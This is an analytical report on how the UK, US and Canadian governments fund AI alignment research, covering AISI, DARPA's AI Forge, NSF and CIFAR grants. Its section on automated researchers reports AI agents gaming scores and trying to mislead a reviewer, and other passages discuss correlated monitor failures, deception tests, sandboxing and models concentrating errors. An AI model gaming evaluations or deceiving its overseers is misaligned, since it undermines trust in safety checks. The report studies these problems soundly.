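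The papers came from applied fields such as medicine and law, so the figures may not hold for alignment research. Gringras and Salahshoor also did not test the cause, though they recommend that funders provide paid access to models. That access would help with evaluations and studies of AI judges, but mechanistic interpretability also requires the weights, which the Alignment Project's cloud credits, worth up to £5m, don't provide. OpenAI itself says that outsiders often find it difficult to do research on frontier models with large amounts of computing.

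Slow grants are a better fit for theory, because a proof about debate between AI systems does not become obsolete when a lab releases a new model. A safeguard test can be out of date within weeks, so an in-house institute with early access to new models is better placed to do that testing.

### What should grants buy if AI can do the research?

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that AI agents could already do some alignment research cheaply. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes how teams of five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on ten problems, including deception, sycophancy and reward hacking. It follows Anthropic's April study of scalable oversight, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026).

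For each problem, other agents first surveyed the published research. The five then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, sharing their results. Each proposed a training method, wrote a short paper describing it, trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one GPU and received a score. They could not copy answers from a stronger model or train on the benchmarks. For each benchmark, the score was the share of the gap to perfection that the method closed:

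share closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

The researchers combined the scores on the three to five benchmarks for each problem using a geometric mean, which is zero if any score fails to improve. They rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

Anthropic reports that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap. For all ten problems, the top method also improved a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

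The researchers also paid 28 people with experience in AI safety to spend up to eight hours each devising a method. On all seven problems the participants tackled, the agents' best method beat the best human one, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the participants could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Anthropic's chart for deception compares the agents' 85% with an average of 20% for the human proposals, but the agents' lead over the best human proposal was only 20%.

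Even so, each agent costs only about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 an hour for a person. Five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost $960, less than the $1,200 for one person's eight hours, although the $960 excludes the computing used for training.

In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. In 60 hours, it closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model. This comparison probably overstates how well Sonnet did, because it had spent those hours improving its results on the same kind of automated audit that produced the final scores.

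Automated checks flagged 39 of the 1,601 attempts as cheating. In 26 of them, an agent resubmitted the same method to try for a higher score by chance, and in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer. The agents, the monitor that approved their code and the reviewer that confirmed the cheating all used Opus 4.8, so they may share blind spots.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), written by researchers at AISI, argues that automated research could make a dangerous model look safe even if no agent intends to deceive anyone. Suppose three checks each miss a dangerous model 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three miss it once in 1,000 cases, but if they always miss the same models, all three miss it once in ten. Agents with the same weights and training data are likely to make related mistakes, and training them for human approval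 favours errors that people don't notice.

If systems like Anthropic's keep improving, a grant that pays people to raise scores on public benchmarks will buy very little, because a lab can do the same work for a few thousand dollars. People would add more by finding failures that nobody yet measures and building tests for them. Chen and colleagues say their agents need a benchmark to work towards, and suggest a similar division of labour, in which people choose the tests, agents search for methods and people refine the results.

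Grants should also pay for work whose results are hard to check, such as deciding whether several pieces of safety evidence are independent. Bowkis and colleagues consider this a central unsolved problem, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not extend to such research.

New ideas would still be valuable. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods built on one published technique, and in a single trial the agents closed 29.4% of the gap with the literature survey and 20.7% without it. Giving them a human idea to start from did not help, but they had already read a lot of human research. Anthropic has released the code, so universities can run similar searches. Grants for that work should go mostly to computing and model access instead of salaries.

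## How does the United Kingdom fund alignment research?

The UK pays for alignment research mainly through AISI, which began as a body for testing models. The government set up a taskforce on frontier AI in 2023 and turned it into the AI Safety Institute that November. The government's Budget announcement the following spring, *Spring Budget puts UK on fast-track to becoming science and technology superpower*, still described the institute's goal as testing the most advanced AI systems.

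The AI Security Institute (AISI) published an alignment research agenda in May 2025 and opened the Alignment Project in July. Ministers had given the institute its current name that February, which made it reasonable to expect more work on crime and national security and less on alignment.

### The budget to 2029/30

The science department, DSIT (2025), gave AISI £66m for 2025/26 and plans to give it £60m in each of the next four years. This is a 9% cut before inflation, although DSIT says the allocation reflects a plan to maintain current operations. If prices rose by 2% a year, £60m in 2029/30 would be worth about £55m in 2025/26 prices, a real cut of about 16%. DSIT's total research budget will grow in real terms over the same period. AISI's allocation is the smallest of the nine in the plan, at about 0.4% of the total. DSIT calls its figures a guide and can move money between years and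 programmes.

The Budget of 28 October 2026 added £120m to the funding of the AI Security Institute (AISI), but HM Treasury's description of the money doesn't say how many years it covers. HM Treasury did say that £23m for the AI Economics Institute, which studies AI's effects on jobs and growth, would cover three years. If AISI's £120m also covers three years, from 2027/28 to 2029/30, its budget will rise from £60m to £100m a year. If AISI had to spend it all in one year, its budget would rise to £180m and then fall back to £60m, which is a poor way to fund research that takes several years. HM Treasury's *Budget 2026* (2026) also refers to a coming spending review, which could change the later allocations.

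HM Treasury says the £120m will pay for testing and research to understand what AI systems can do, and for technical standards to reduce the risks. Its description doesn't reserve any of the money for alignment. AISI could count alignment grants as research, but the political pressure was about security. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* links the announcement to incidents in which OpenAI and Anthropic models caused security problems during testing. Two days before the announcement, governments and companies around the world had shut down websites because AI models had found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language. The industry group techUK had also asked for more AISI funding in its Budget submission, and it welcomed the increase as a boost to Britain's credibility on security and resilience.

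### Looking for gaps in a safety case

The alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) chooses research problems by trying to write the safety case that a developer would one day need. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *UK AISI’s Alignment Team*, the research agenda from May 2025, describes this method. Nobody can yet write a complete safety case for very advanced AI. The agenda states that no known technical safeguard is reliable for systems more capable than artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people.

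The team therefore sketches the argument, marks the steps that nobody can yet support, and turns each gap into a research problem. It then looks for people outside alignment with the right expertise, such as complexity theorists, and offers to fund them.

The first sketches concern honesty, which the team considers easier to define than other parts of alignment. A deceptive system could hide the information its developers need, while people could ask an honest one whether a plan would cause harm. The team's main example is debate between two AI systems before a human judge. To show that training by debate has produced a trustworthy system, a developer would have to defend four claims.

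| Claim | What could make it false | Research that might help |
|---|---|---|
| Training taught the systems to debate well | A model avoids trying some strategies, so training never rewards them | Train models to do this deliberately, then look for ways to detect and prevent it |
| A system that debates well gives correct answers | An argument is too complicated to refute, or the judge is always wrong on some topic | New rules for the debate |
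| Behaviour stays similar after release | Real use differs from training | Continue training during use |
| It is enough to be correct most of the time | The few errors come where they do most damage | Average over many answers instead of relying on one |

Theoretical work has already challenged the second claim. In some debates, a dishonest system can build an argument in polynomial time that an honest one would need exponential time to refute. Suppose an argument with n steps takes n² units of work to build and 2ⁿ to refute. A 10-step argument would take 100 units to build and 1,024 to refute, while a 50-step argument would take 2,500 to build and more than a quadrillion to refute. The judge would then see an argument that nobody could refute in the time available, and training would reward it.

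For the fourth claim, the team wants what it calls asymptotic guarantees, which are proofs that training will produce the desired behaviour given enough data, time and network capacity. The team prefers them because experiments on current models may not carry over to stronger ones, and a full formal proof about a real network may be too hard. Such a guarantee is usually for a success rate of 1 − ε, where ε is a small error rate. Learning theory normally treats the remaining errors as random, so most of them might be harmless. But a capable model that could control where it fails might concentrate its errors on the few questions that matter most.

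The method also narrows the job of interpretability researchers. One gap is how to find inputs that would make a trained model behave badly. Researchers can work on this without explaining the whole network, and people designing debates can proceed as if someone else will solve it. The team thinks most of its problems can be separated this way, and that ten times as many theorists could work on alignment without running out of existing questions.

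That may be optimistic. One reader of the agenda replied that debate itself probably wouldn't work, though many of the problems would be useful anyway, and doubted that researchers could define something as broad as systematic human error before applying the definition. The team responded by assuming that people are wrong on some unknown, small share of questions, and by designing a debate that reports uncertainty if those errors could change the result. This assumption is weaker than assuming that people's errors are unbiased, but the team accepted that it is still a big one. Whatever the protocol, a sketch only helps to find gaps in an argument that somebody has thought of making, so a danger outside the argument may never become a research problem.

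### How the Alignment Project chose 60 teams

The Alignment Project was the AI Security Institute's main attempt to get outsiders working on these gaps. Universities, non-profits and companies anywhere in the world could apply. *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* limited the first application to 500 words on the problem, 500 on the timetable and expected results, and 200 on the budget. Applicants also listed five relevant pieces of earlier work.

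The AI Security Institute (AISI) received at least 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It judged whether each proposal was relevant, feasible, innovative and useful in practice, and whether the team could deliver it. About one in eight reached the second stage, where almost 60% won funding. AISI therefore rejected most applicants on the basis of about 1,200 words each. Its timetable allowed one week between the deadline and the shortlist, so its reviewers had to assess more than 110 applications a day unless AISI took longer than planned.

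The AI Security Institute (AISI) then assigned each shortlisted team a research sponsor, who had four weeks to help the applicants improve their plan and budget. A sponsor can help an economist who has never worked on AI see which version of an idea would be useful to a developer. AISI could also use the arrangement to steer applicants' ideas towards its own. A panel that excluded the sponsors made the final assessment, so no sponsor marked a proposal they had helped to write.

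AISI's criterion asking for original work that goes beyond incremental improvements may count against some very useful projects. For example, checking whether a published lie detector works is almost by definition incremental, but AISI's own researchers found serious problems when they did this. The five criteria also don't include additionality, which is whether the research would happen without the grant. AISI does consider this in its smaller Challenge Fund, where applicants should propose research that would not happen otherwise.

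AISI put together a different mix of cash, Amazon Web Services computing credits and specialist advice for each winner. An equal split of the £27m would give each of the 60 projects £450,000, but this average is a poor guide to a typical award, because a theorist may need little more than a salary, while an experimental team could take much of its award in credits. The fund also offered investment from its venture capital backers, which would suit only research that leads to something a company can sell.

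A university can manage payment in arrears because it can cover salaries until AISI pays. A small non-profit may have to borrow or ask for an exceptional advance. The rule protects public money from teams that don't deliver, but it burdens the newcomers AISI wants to attract.

AISI aimed to tell applicants its decisions by 19 November 2025. It announced the awards in February 2026, so either the decisions were late or AISI waited to publish them.

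### Three of the funded projects

The AI Security Institute says its portfolio includes mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science, and highlights three projects to show this range.

LawZero, a non-profit founded by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, is building a system called Scientist AI. One component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, and they communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible, to reduce the risk that it deceives people or pursues hidden aims. The system also tracks where its web data came from and how much to trust it. Of the three projects, this is the closest to scalable oversight. The readable exchange between the components is probably its weak point, because a model's written reasoning can differ from the computation that produced its answer.

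The second project brings in economists, led by Dirk Bergemann at Yale and Stephen Morris at MIT. They work on mechanism design, the study of how to write rules so that participants with their own aims still produce the result the designer wants. They also study information design, or what each participant should be allowed to know. Developers can make an AI system forget, which economists can't do with people. For example, an agent with no memory of earlier safety tests can't use them to recognise the next one. The team wants to work out when this "memory design" would help.

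At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are studying optimisers, the algorithms that adjust a network's weights during training. Many sets of weights can fit the same training data, and nobody can reliably predict which set a standard optimiser will reach. Their method, Energy Conserving Descent, moves through the possible weights somewhat like a ball rolling without friction, and its designers can calculate how likely it is to end up in each region. If this works on a large network, researchers might be able to steer training away from simple but misaligned solutions. The team will also test whether a change to the network can speed up training and improve performance. Labs would want those gains whether or not they made models safer, so this project may carry some of the capability risk that worries critics of alignment funding.

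None of the three is mainly about AI feedback, mechanistic interpretability or the testing of trained models. AISI chose them for their variety, so they can't show how the £27m is divided between subjects, but they do show that AISI followed its plan to recruit from other fields. The economists in particular might never have taken up the problem without the fund. It is much less certain that an economic model of an AI agent will be useful to developers.

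### The second round

In its August 2026 notice, the AI Security Institute (AISI) gave no reason for backing away from the second round it had promised in February. A second round of the same size would cost £27m, or 45% of AISI's original 2026/27 budget if no partners contributed. AISI already knew that budget when it made the promise, because DSIT had published it in October 2025, so something other than the budget probably changed. Partners may have offered less than AISI hoped, or AISI may have decided to wait for results from the first 60 projects. Staff time could be another reason, since 101 shortlisted teams each needed a sponsor for four weeks. AISI was also dealing with the cyber-testing incident of July 2026, although its alignment staff may have had little to do with that.

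The extra £120m came two months after the notice and could pay for a new round. AISI had also said that it expected to run other academic grants, so it may still fund alignment research after this programme ends. But the uncertain schedule makes it hard for researchers to plan, because a professor who moves a group into a new field has to know whether there will be money when the first grant ends. Roughly 740 applicants received nothing in the first round, including 41 teams whose proposals sponsors had spent weeks improving. Much of that work will be lost unless another funder takes up those proposals.

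### Other public money

The AI Security Institute's Challenge Fund opened in March 2025, before the Alignment Project. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* gives its size as £5m. Grants range from £50,000 to £200,000, so the fund could support between 25 and 100 of them. Only academic institutions and non-profits can apply. The fund concentrates on misuse and attacks, but the institute also welcomes proposals on other aspects of safe and secure AI, so a small alignment study could qualify. The process is much like the Alignment Project's, with a short first application and a sponsor for those who pass that stage. It should take eight to ten weeks from application to decision.

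AISI's first scheme was the systemic safety grants, which the government announced at the Seoul AI summit in 2024. They fund research on society's resilience, which is a separate problem from alignment. For example, if many hospitals relied on one model and it went offline, patients could suffer even if the model had always done what its developer intended.

ARIA has far more money than AISI and can take bigger risks with it. DSIT plans to raise ARIA's budget from £184m in 2025/26 to £400m in 2029/30, a total of £1.22bn over the last four years of the plan. The budget covers research in many fields, only some of it on AI. ARIA designed its Safeguarded AI programme around mathematical proof. People describe a setting, such as a power grid, in a mathematical model and specify which outcomes are acceptable. An AI system then proposes a way to run the grid, with a proof that the outcomes will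 stay within those limits, and a simpler program checks the proof. Users wouldn't have to trust the AI system, but they would have to trust the model of the grid, because the proof can't cover a fault that the model leaves out. This makes the approach more promising for well-understood machinery than for an assistant that talks to millions of people.

UKRI's £1.6bn AI strategy is the largest source of funding and the hardest to connect with alignment. One of its six priorities is "championing responsible and trustworthy AI", but UKRI doesn't say how much of the money is for that. The announcement gives figures for some projects, worth up to £423m, but these are for scientific discovery, cloud computing and a supercomputer in Cambridge, and the government had already announced them all. UKRI's clearest example of safety work is a group of fellows placed in government departments and regulators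 to study subjects such as AI regulation, safety and public trust. They may improve policy, but they aren't working on how to train or inspect models.

UKRI thinks explainable AI is one of the areas in which Britain can lead. This overlaps with mechanistic interpretability but also includes simpler aids, such as telling a loan applicant which facts counted against them. UKRI's announcement doesn't mention alignment, post-training or AI feedback.

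Some UKRI money reaches alignment researchers through the Alignment Project, which UKRI backs. UKRI's planned investments in mathematics and computer science may also fund theory that alignment researchers can use. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology notes that the £1.6bn includes work UKRI does on the department's behalf, and that this part could still change. If UKRI spent 1% of the total on alignment, it would spend £16m over four years, more than half of what the Alignment Project raised from all its backers.

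## How does the United States fund alignment research?

The closest American counterpart to the UK's Alignment Project is AI Forge, a programme led by DARPA, the military's agency for high-risk research. DARPA usually calls the subject "control" rather than alignment, and defines control as techniques for building AI systems that "reliably execute human intent". This is close to the usual definition of alignment and broader than what most researchers mean by control.

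### From a recommendation to a programme

AI Forge began as one recommendation in the AI Action Plan of July 2025. AGORA's copy of the plan recommends that DARPA lead a programme with US CAISI and NSF "to advance AI interpretability, AI control systems, and adversarial robustness". The reason is largely military, since the armed forces can't safely rely on an AI system where lives are at stake if nobody can predict how it will behave. Breaking Defense's *How the Pentagon plays into Trump's sprawling artificial intelligence 'Action Plan'* counts about 19 actions involving the Defense Department and notes that the plan only recommends them, whereas an executive order would direct them.

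The White House repeated the priority two months later in its annual guidance on research budgets, *Fiscal Year (FY) 2027 Administration Research and Development Budget Priorities* (Vought and Kratsios, 2025). Russell Vought runs the White House budget office and Michael Kratsios runs its Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). The guidance told agencies what to favour in the year that began in October 2026. Its areas of emphasis for AI include interpretability, controllability, steerability, robustness and better methods of evaluation.

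Under the memo, agencies should also support replication studies where possible. Such studies would be valuable in interpretability, as AISI's repeat of a lie-detector study showed. But the memo was guidance for preparing agencies' budget requests, and Congress still had to provide the money.

At DARPA's workshop in January 2026, the eight frontier companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies agreed on 15 research challenges, five each for interpretability, control and robustness. When DARPA published them in June, it gave universities three weeks to describe what they could contribute.

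### Universities, companies and agencies in one forum

DARPA plans to run AI Forge through a forum of universities, frontier AI companies and government agencies, administered by a nonprofit. The forum will choose, fund and manage the research. University teams will lead the projects and have access to frontier models and far more computing power than most universities could afford.

DARPA's request for information, *AI Forge Program* (2026), describes projects that would each receive between $750,000 and $3m, or possibly more, and last up to a year. DARPA expects to make several awards a year. Projects in the first cycle are capped at $1.5m each.

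Short projects suit a field that changes quickly, but they are less suited to training new researchers. A doctoral student needs several years of funding, so a professor would have to use existing staff or hire someone for a few months. Because the research questions are revised every six months, they could also change twice before a one-year project ends, and the team might finish work on a question that DARPA no longer considers urgent.

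DARPA expects to limit key research roles to US citizens and permanent residents. Such restrictions are common in defence work, but they exclude many capable people from these roles, including foreign academics on temporary visas. The Alignment Project, by contrast, took applications from anywhere in the world.

DARPA's publication terms are relatively open for a military programme. It wants participants to share their intellectual property, preferably under a liberal open-source licence, and told universities that couldn't accept a shared arrangement not to respond. Open release would let civilian researchers and rival labs use the results. However, participants could also meet the basic requirement by sharing results only within the forum, and DARPA asked universities whether they could handle classified research, so some findings may not become public.

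Companies gain a lot from the arrangement. They helped define the challenges, and once they join the forum their representatives can read the universities' responses. On its programme page, DARPA promises them greater credibility in national security and the use of "the nation's top university talent". The arrangement could help useful research reach a developer, a step missing from AISI's published procedure. It could also leave universities doing work that the companies would otherwise have paid for.

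### Control and robustness

Much of the control research on DARPA's list would count as alignment research anywhere. One challenge is that a training objective can fail to capture what people wanted, or a skill that works in training can fail badly in a new situation. DARPA wants models that recognise the limits of their competence and ask for help when the stakes are high. Such a model would need to estimate its own uncertainty reliably, and researchers would have to show that it uses this estimate when deciding whether to act.

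The other control challenges address the possibility that training may not be enough. They cover sandboxes for agents whose goals may differ from their operators', ways to correct an agent while it is working, and records of where each part of an AI system came from. These records matter more as AI agents write code and training data for other systems, because a fault in one can spread to the next. DARPA also wants tests that predict how an agent will perform in real use, including tests for deception and for changes in its goals. These tests address problems similar to those behind AISI's concerns about evaluation awareness.

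Robustness research instead assumes that someone is attacking the system. An attacker might add a few malicious files to the training data, take over one agent in a group, or use another AI to probe for weaknesses thousands of times a second. A model could fail under such an attack even if it pursues exactly what its developer intended. Some defences would also help with alignment, since a test that finds a backdoor planted by an attacker might also find a hidden objective that arose in training.

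One robustness challenge, on continual learning, shows how military needs can affect safety research. In continual learning, a system keeps learning from new data after its release. DARPA acknowledges that this creates serious vulnerabilities but argues that the benefits in the field outweigh the risks, and it asks researchers to make continual learning secure. A civilian safety funder might first ask whether such systems should be in use at all. A model is harder to evaluate if its behaviour can change after the test, and better methods for continual learning would also make AI systems more capable.

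### What is known about the budget

By early October 2026, a release from the Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department, had listed "AI Forge ($40 million)" among the areas covered by a new agreement between the department and NSF. The St. Kitts Nevis Observer reprinted the release as *United States*. The release doesn't specify how many years the money covers or how much each agency will pay. It does place another item, $200m for automated laboratories, in the defence plan that starts in fiscal 2028.

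The $40m would pay for 26 projects at the first-cycle ceiling of $1.5m each. Six such projects a year would cost $9m, so the money would last a little over four years. These estimates exclude administration and any cloud computing that the programme pays for separately. At the exchange rate implied by OpenAI's gift to the Alignment Project, $40m is about £30m, slightly more than that fund's £27m.

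The agreement describes AI Forge as an area of "joint interest" and makes any collaboration subject to each agency's available resources, so it is a weaker commitment than a signed award. In late October, DARPA's programme page still described the forum in the future tense and named no funded projects.

The programme's website listed 129 participating institutions in August. These are almost certainly the universities that answered DARPA's request for information, which DARPA says drew nearly 130 responses, with only one allowed per university. "Participating" may therefore mean only that a university sent in a description of its skills, of eight pages at most. DARPA takes the number of responses as proof of urgent national demand, but a university had little to lose by responding. If all 129 applied and DARPA made six awards a year, fewer than one in 20 would win in any year.

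The programme has at least reached people who already work on alignment. *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, a post on the forum LessWrong, advertised the challenges and planned project sizes to readers, many of whom follow alignment research closely. Those readers would still need to apply through a university, because DARPA rejected submissions from individual academics.

### The National Science Foundation

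NSF, the government's main civilian funder of computer science, has funded AI safety research more directly. In 2023 it opened Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, a $20m grant programme run with the philanthropic funders Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. In 2024 it gave a team led by Northeastern University $9m for the National Deep Inference Fabric, which lets researchers elsewhere read and change the activations of large open-weight models without running the models themselves. A shared service like this can help dozens of interpretability groups at once, which makes it a good use of a fairly small grant.

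NSF's later announcements have mostly been about other things. *Statement from NSF Chief of Staff Brian Stone*, issued in July 2025 in response to the Action Plan, promised new AI institutes, language models for science, testbeds for evaluating AI systems, and more computing for researchers. The testbeds could help with evaluation, but none of the four is specifically about interpretability or control.

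NSF joined Capital One and Intel in providing $100m for five AI institutes and a central hub, in areas such as mental health, drug development and education. Another area, human-AI collaboration, might include some alignment research. NSF is also contributing $75m, and the chipmaker NVIDIA $77m, to a set of fully open models that the Allen Institute for AI will build for scientists.

The open models may help alignment research more than their purpose suggests. Academics who study a model's internals can test their explanations better if they know what data it was trained on, as the successful auditors in Anthropic's experiment did. If the Allen Institute releases its training data, as it has for earlier models, researchers could check whether a suspicious feature comes from the data. But the models will probably be weaker than the best commercial ones, so some of the behaviour that worries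 AISI may not appear in them.

By 2026 the administration's main AI research effort was the Genesis Mission, which aims to use AI to double the productivity and impact of American research within a decade. The table compares it with AI Forge and some of NSF's commitments.

| Commitment | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| AI Forge | $40m, period not stated | Interpretability, control and robustness |
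| Fully open models | $75m from NSF | AI models for scientists |
| AI institutes | $100m, including company money | Mainly applied research |
| Programmable cloud laboratories | $400m from NSF over four years | Automated experiments |
| Genesis Mission | More than $5bn | AI for scientific discovery |

The Genesis figure comes from the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) and is at least 125 times the figure for AI Forge. The rows shouldn't be added up, because the $5bn may already include the cloud laboratories. Stone's statement of July 2026 presents them as support for the Genesis Mission.

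Proposed budgets also favour defence. Duke University's *President Releases FY 27 Budget Request* reports that the president asked Congress for $1.5 trillion for defence and a 10% cut to non-defence programmes, although AI is among the protected priorities. The 10% is an overall figure, and Congress can reject it. A researcher seeking long-term funding would still notice that the request would increase defence spending, which funds DARPA, and reduce non-defence spending, which funds NSF.

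NSF's guidance for the following year could help or hurt alignment researchers. In *Ushering in a New Golden Age of American Innovation*, Kratsios and Vought (2026) told agencies to prioritise AI work that industry is unlikely to do. Agencies that want to expand later-stage development must also explain why it wouldn't happen without federal support. This is essentially a test of additionality, which would favour studies of when AI judges fail over new interpretability tools.

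The memo also favours basic research in computational complexity, optimisation and the mathematics of control. AISI's alignment team wants work in some of the same fields, so an American theorist could perhaps get a federal grant for research useful to alignment without calling it alignment research.

### US CAISI tests models but isn't a grant-maker

US CAISI, AI Forge's other partner, sits within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. The Biden administration established it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it and gave it six tasks, which the House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026) lists. US CAISI is to

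- be industry's main point of contact in government for AI testing and research
- evaluate AI capabilities and national security risks, such as cyber attacks and chemical weapons
- lead evaluations of American and adversary systems
- develop evaluation methods with other agencies
- make voluntary agreements with AI companies
- help NIST write guidelines and shape international standards.

None of these is to fund outside research on alignment. The closest is the work on evaluation methods, which could help developers find out whether a training technique works. But most of the named risks concern what a model can do for an attacker, and a good test for knowledge of chemical weapons reveals little about whether the model follows its developer's intentions. US CAISI helps guide the research questions in AI Forge, so it may have more influence over alignment research there than through anything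 it pays for itself.

The institute has had little money for its many duties. Congress set aside up to $10m for it in 2024, while AISI had £66m in 2025/26. The Action Plan then added to US CAISI's workload by giving it a part in guidance for federal agencies, twice-yearly meetings on evaluation, tests of Chinese models and a hackathon in which academics would look for weaknesses in AI systems. These duties could easily leave a small staff no time for research.

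Its mandate is also easy to change. Lutnick set the six tasks himself, so a later secretary could replace them without asking Congress. In 2024 the House committee approved a bill to authorise a similar centre, but it had not become law by January 2026. At that time the committee was gathering ideas for legislation to renew the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which sets out what NSF, NIST and other civilian agencies do on AI.

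Kratsios was the committee's only witness that month. Lima-Strong (2026), in *Transcript*, identifies arguments over state AI laws, foreign regulation and the government's use of the chatbot Grok as key moments of the hearing. This selection reflects a journalist's judgment of what was newsworthy, but it suggests that research funding was not the main point of conflict.

### The research plan that OSTP still owes

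The Action Plan called for interpretability, control and robustness to be a priority in a forthcoming National AI Research and Development Strategic Plan, which OSTP is responsible for writing. The strategic plan could matter more than AI Forge because it is meant to guide AI research investment across the federal government. NSF had already asked the public for ideas in April 2025, but the House committee still described the strategic plan as a recommendation in January 2026. *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* (Stan, 2026) reported in August that OSTP still owed an AI plan, which may be this one.

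The White House's *National Security Science & Technology Strategy* (2026), published in August, now fills part of the earlier document's role and includes an updated list of critical technologies. The list's 12 subfields under AI and autonomy include "Interpretability and control" and "Adversarial robustness and AI security", but post-training and AI feedback are again missing.

The strategy tells agencies to include a dedicated focus on each critical technology in their research. But it counts AI and autonomy as one technology, so an agency could comply by funding drone swarms or battlefield sensors and spend nothing on understanding models. It would be harder to neglect interpretability under a research plan that made it a separate priority and named an agency to carry it out.

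Stan also notes that the list omits open-weight AI. The listed subfields are only examples, so the omission isn't a decision against open models. The Action Plan had called such models essential for academic research, and they are especially important for interpretability. If the government later treated them mainly as a security problem, it could make it harder to do the research it wants to fund.

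### Security as a reason to fund alignment

Framing alignment research as a security matter gave it a place in a strategy that is otherwise hostile to much of what earlier governments called AI safety. The Action Plan that launched AI Forge also removes several subjects from the federal framework for managing AI risk. Interpretability survived because its supporters could present it as something soldiers need. Breaking Defense reported that the Pentagon's "responsible AI" work, which expanded under President Biden, also survived with the White House's approval.

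This approach also has a good practical case. A commander has strong reasons to want a system that reports its own uncertainty, and the military can pay for reliability that ordinary customers don't yet demand. DARPA argues solving these problems could benefit the whole field. An explanation of why a model didn't follow an instruction would be just as useful to a hospital, and Breaking Defense suggests the unpredictability of generative AI is a problem even when the stakes are lower.

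But DARPA selects problems for their importance to national security, and some alignment problems don't qualify. Misaligned chatbots that flatter lonely users or encourage delusions affect far more people than faulty targeting systems do, yet they have no obvious place among the 15 challenges. DARPA also writes mainly about the operator's intent. A military system should usually follow its operator's orders, but the developer of a consumer product, the business that deploys the model and the person using it may all want different things, and alignment researchers have to work out whose intentions should prevail.

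DARPA also tends to assume in its questions that the system will be used. It asks researchers to design sandboxes "without degrading mission effectiveness" and corrections that don't interrupt fast operations. These demands are reasonable for equipment that will be deployed anyway, but they may discourage a team from reporting that a method is only safe if the agent works much more slowly, or that no current method is safe enough.

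Several people outside government have proposed civilian funding, such as the fast NSF grants in Kraprayoon's memo and the grants and prizes in the Federation of American Scientists' memo. Kraprayoon's scheme would cost about as much each year as AI Forge's budget, which covers an unspecified period. Like the administration, both memos appeal to security or American leadership, but they propose funding a wider set of researchers.

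A civilian programme would also have weaknesses. NSF's usual reviews are slow, its budget is less secure, and academics would still struggle to get access to frontier models without the companies' help. The two routes could work well together if NSF paid for theory, replication and research on consumer systems while DARPA paid for problems specific to defence. The agreement between NSF and the Department of War could support this division, but so far it has drawn NSF, the main civilian funder, further into a programme whose questions come from defence agencies and AI companies.

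## What do Canada, the European Union and Asian and Pacific governments fund?

Outside Britain and the United States, Canada has the clearest record of public money going to alignment research. Its government set up the Canadian AI Safety Institute in November 2024 and put CIFAR (the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research), a charity that funds scientists in many fields, in charge of the institute's independent research. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, the federal department that provides the money, lists the grant as C$27m from 8 November 2024 to 31 March 2029, or about C$6m a year.

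The department expects new knowledge, trained researchers and information that policymakers can use. It also lists "knowledge transfer", but doesn't ask for evidence that any AI developer has adopted the results.

### Canada's first grants

CIFAR's programme started with safety problems other than alignment. Its directors planned to begin with known and emerging risks rather than the possibility that a far more intelligent AI could threaten humanity's survival (Lowey, 2025, *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers*). The first ten grants were worth C$100,000 each for one year and covered subjects such as foreign misinformation, private data in image generators and the safety of automated chemistry laboratories (Brooks, 2025, *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program*).

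Three of the ten were closely related to alignment. In one, Gillian Hadfield is using debate between AI agents to test and improve their reasoning about social norms. Hadfield is interested in questions on which people's values differ, whereas AISI mainly studies debate as a way to get correct answers.

Sheila McIlraith's project combines reward modelling with written specifications of how an agent should behave. Her system might, for example, turn a company's training manual into formal rules. People can inspect a rule such as "get approval before making a payment" more easily than a reward model's scores, and a program can check whether the agent followed the rule. The system still has to translate the manual correctly, and the manual has to cover the situation.

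Yoshua Bengio's project trains a model to suggest hidden reasons for a statement and to assess how accurate they are. It uses generative flow networks, which learn to produce each candidate with a probability proportional to its score:

probability of an explanation ∝ its score

If two explanations score 3 and 1, the network should produce the first 75% of the time and the second 25%. Ordinary reinforcement learning, without a penalty for moving away from the starting model, would favour only the first. Keeping the lower-scoring explanation is useful if it might be true, especially in a system that monitors an AI agent for danger.

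*A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (Davidson, 2026) reports that CIFAR gave C$2.4m to 12 projects in 2025. The ten small grants account for C$1m, and the other C$1.4m appears to have gone to two larger networks, one on fake evidence in courts and one on linguistic inequality. Neither subject has much to do with whether a model pursues its developer's intentions.

For the next round, CIFAR's *Catalyst Projects on Sociotechnical Considerations in AI Safety* (2025) invited applications led by researchers in the social sciences and humanities. *CIFAR awards over $1M to support sociotechnical challenges in AI safety* (Davidson, 2026) lists the eight winners, including a project on how to align a language model with a community whose members disagree.

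That team wants to measure how strongly people hold their preferences. A reward model trained on simple comparisons learns only which answer each person chose, so four people with a slight preference can outvote one who cares a great deal. One technique the team will use is quadratic voting, in which people can buy several votes on a question:

cost in credits = votes²

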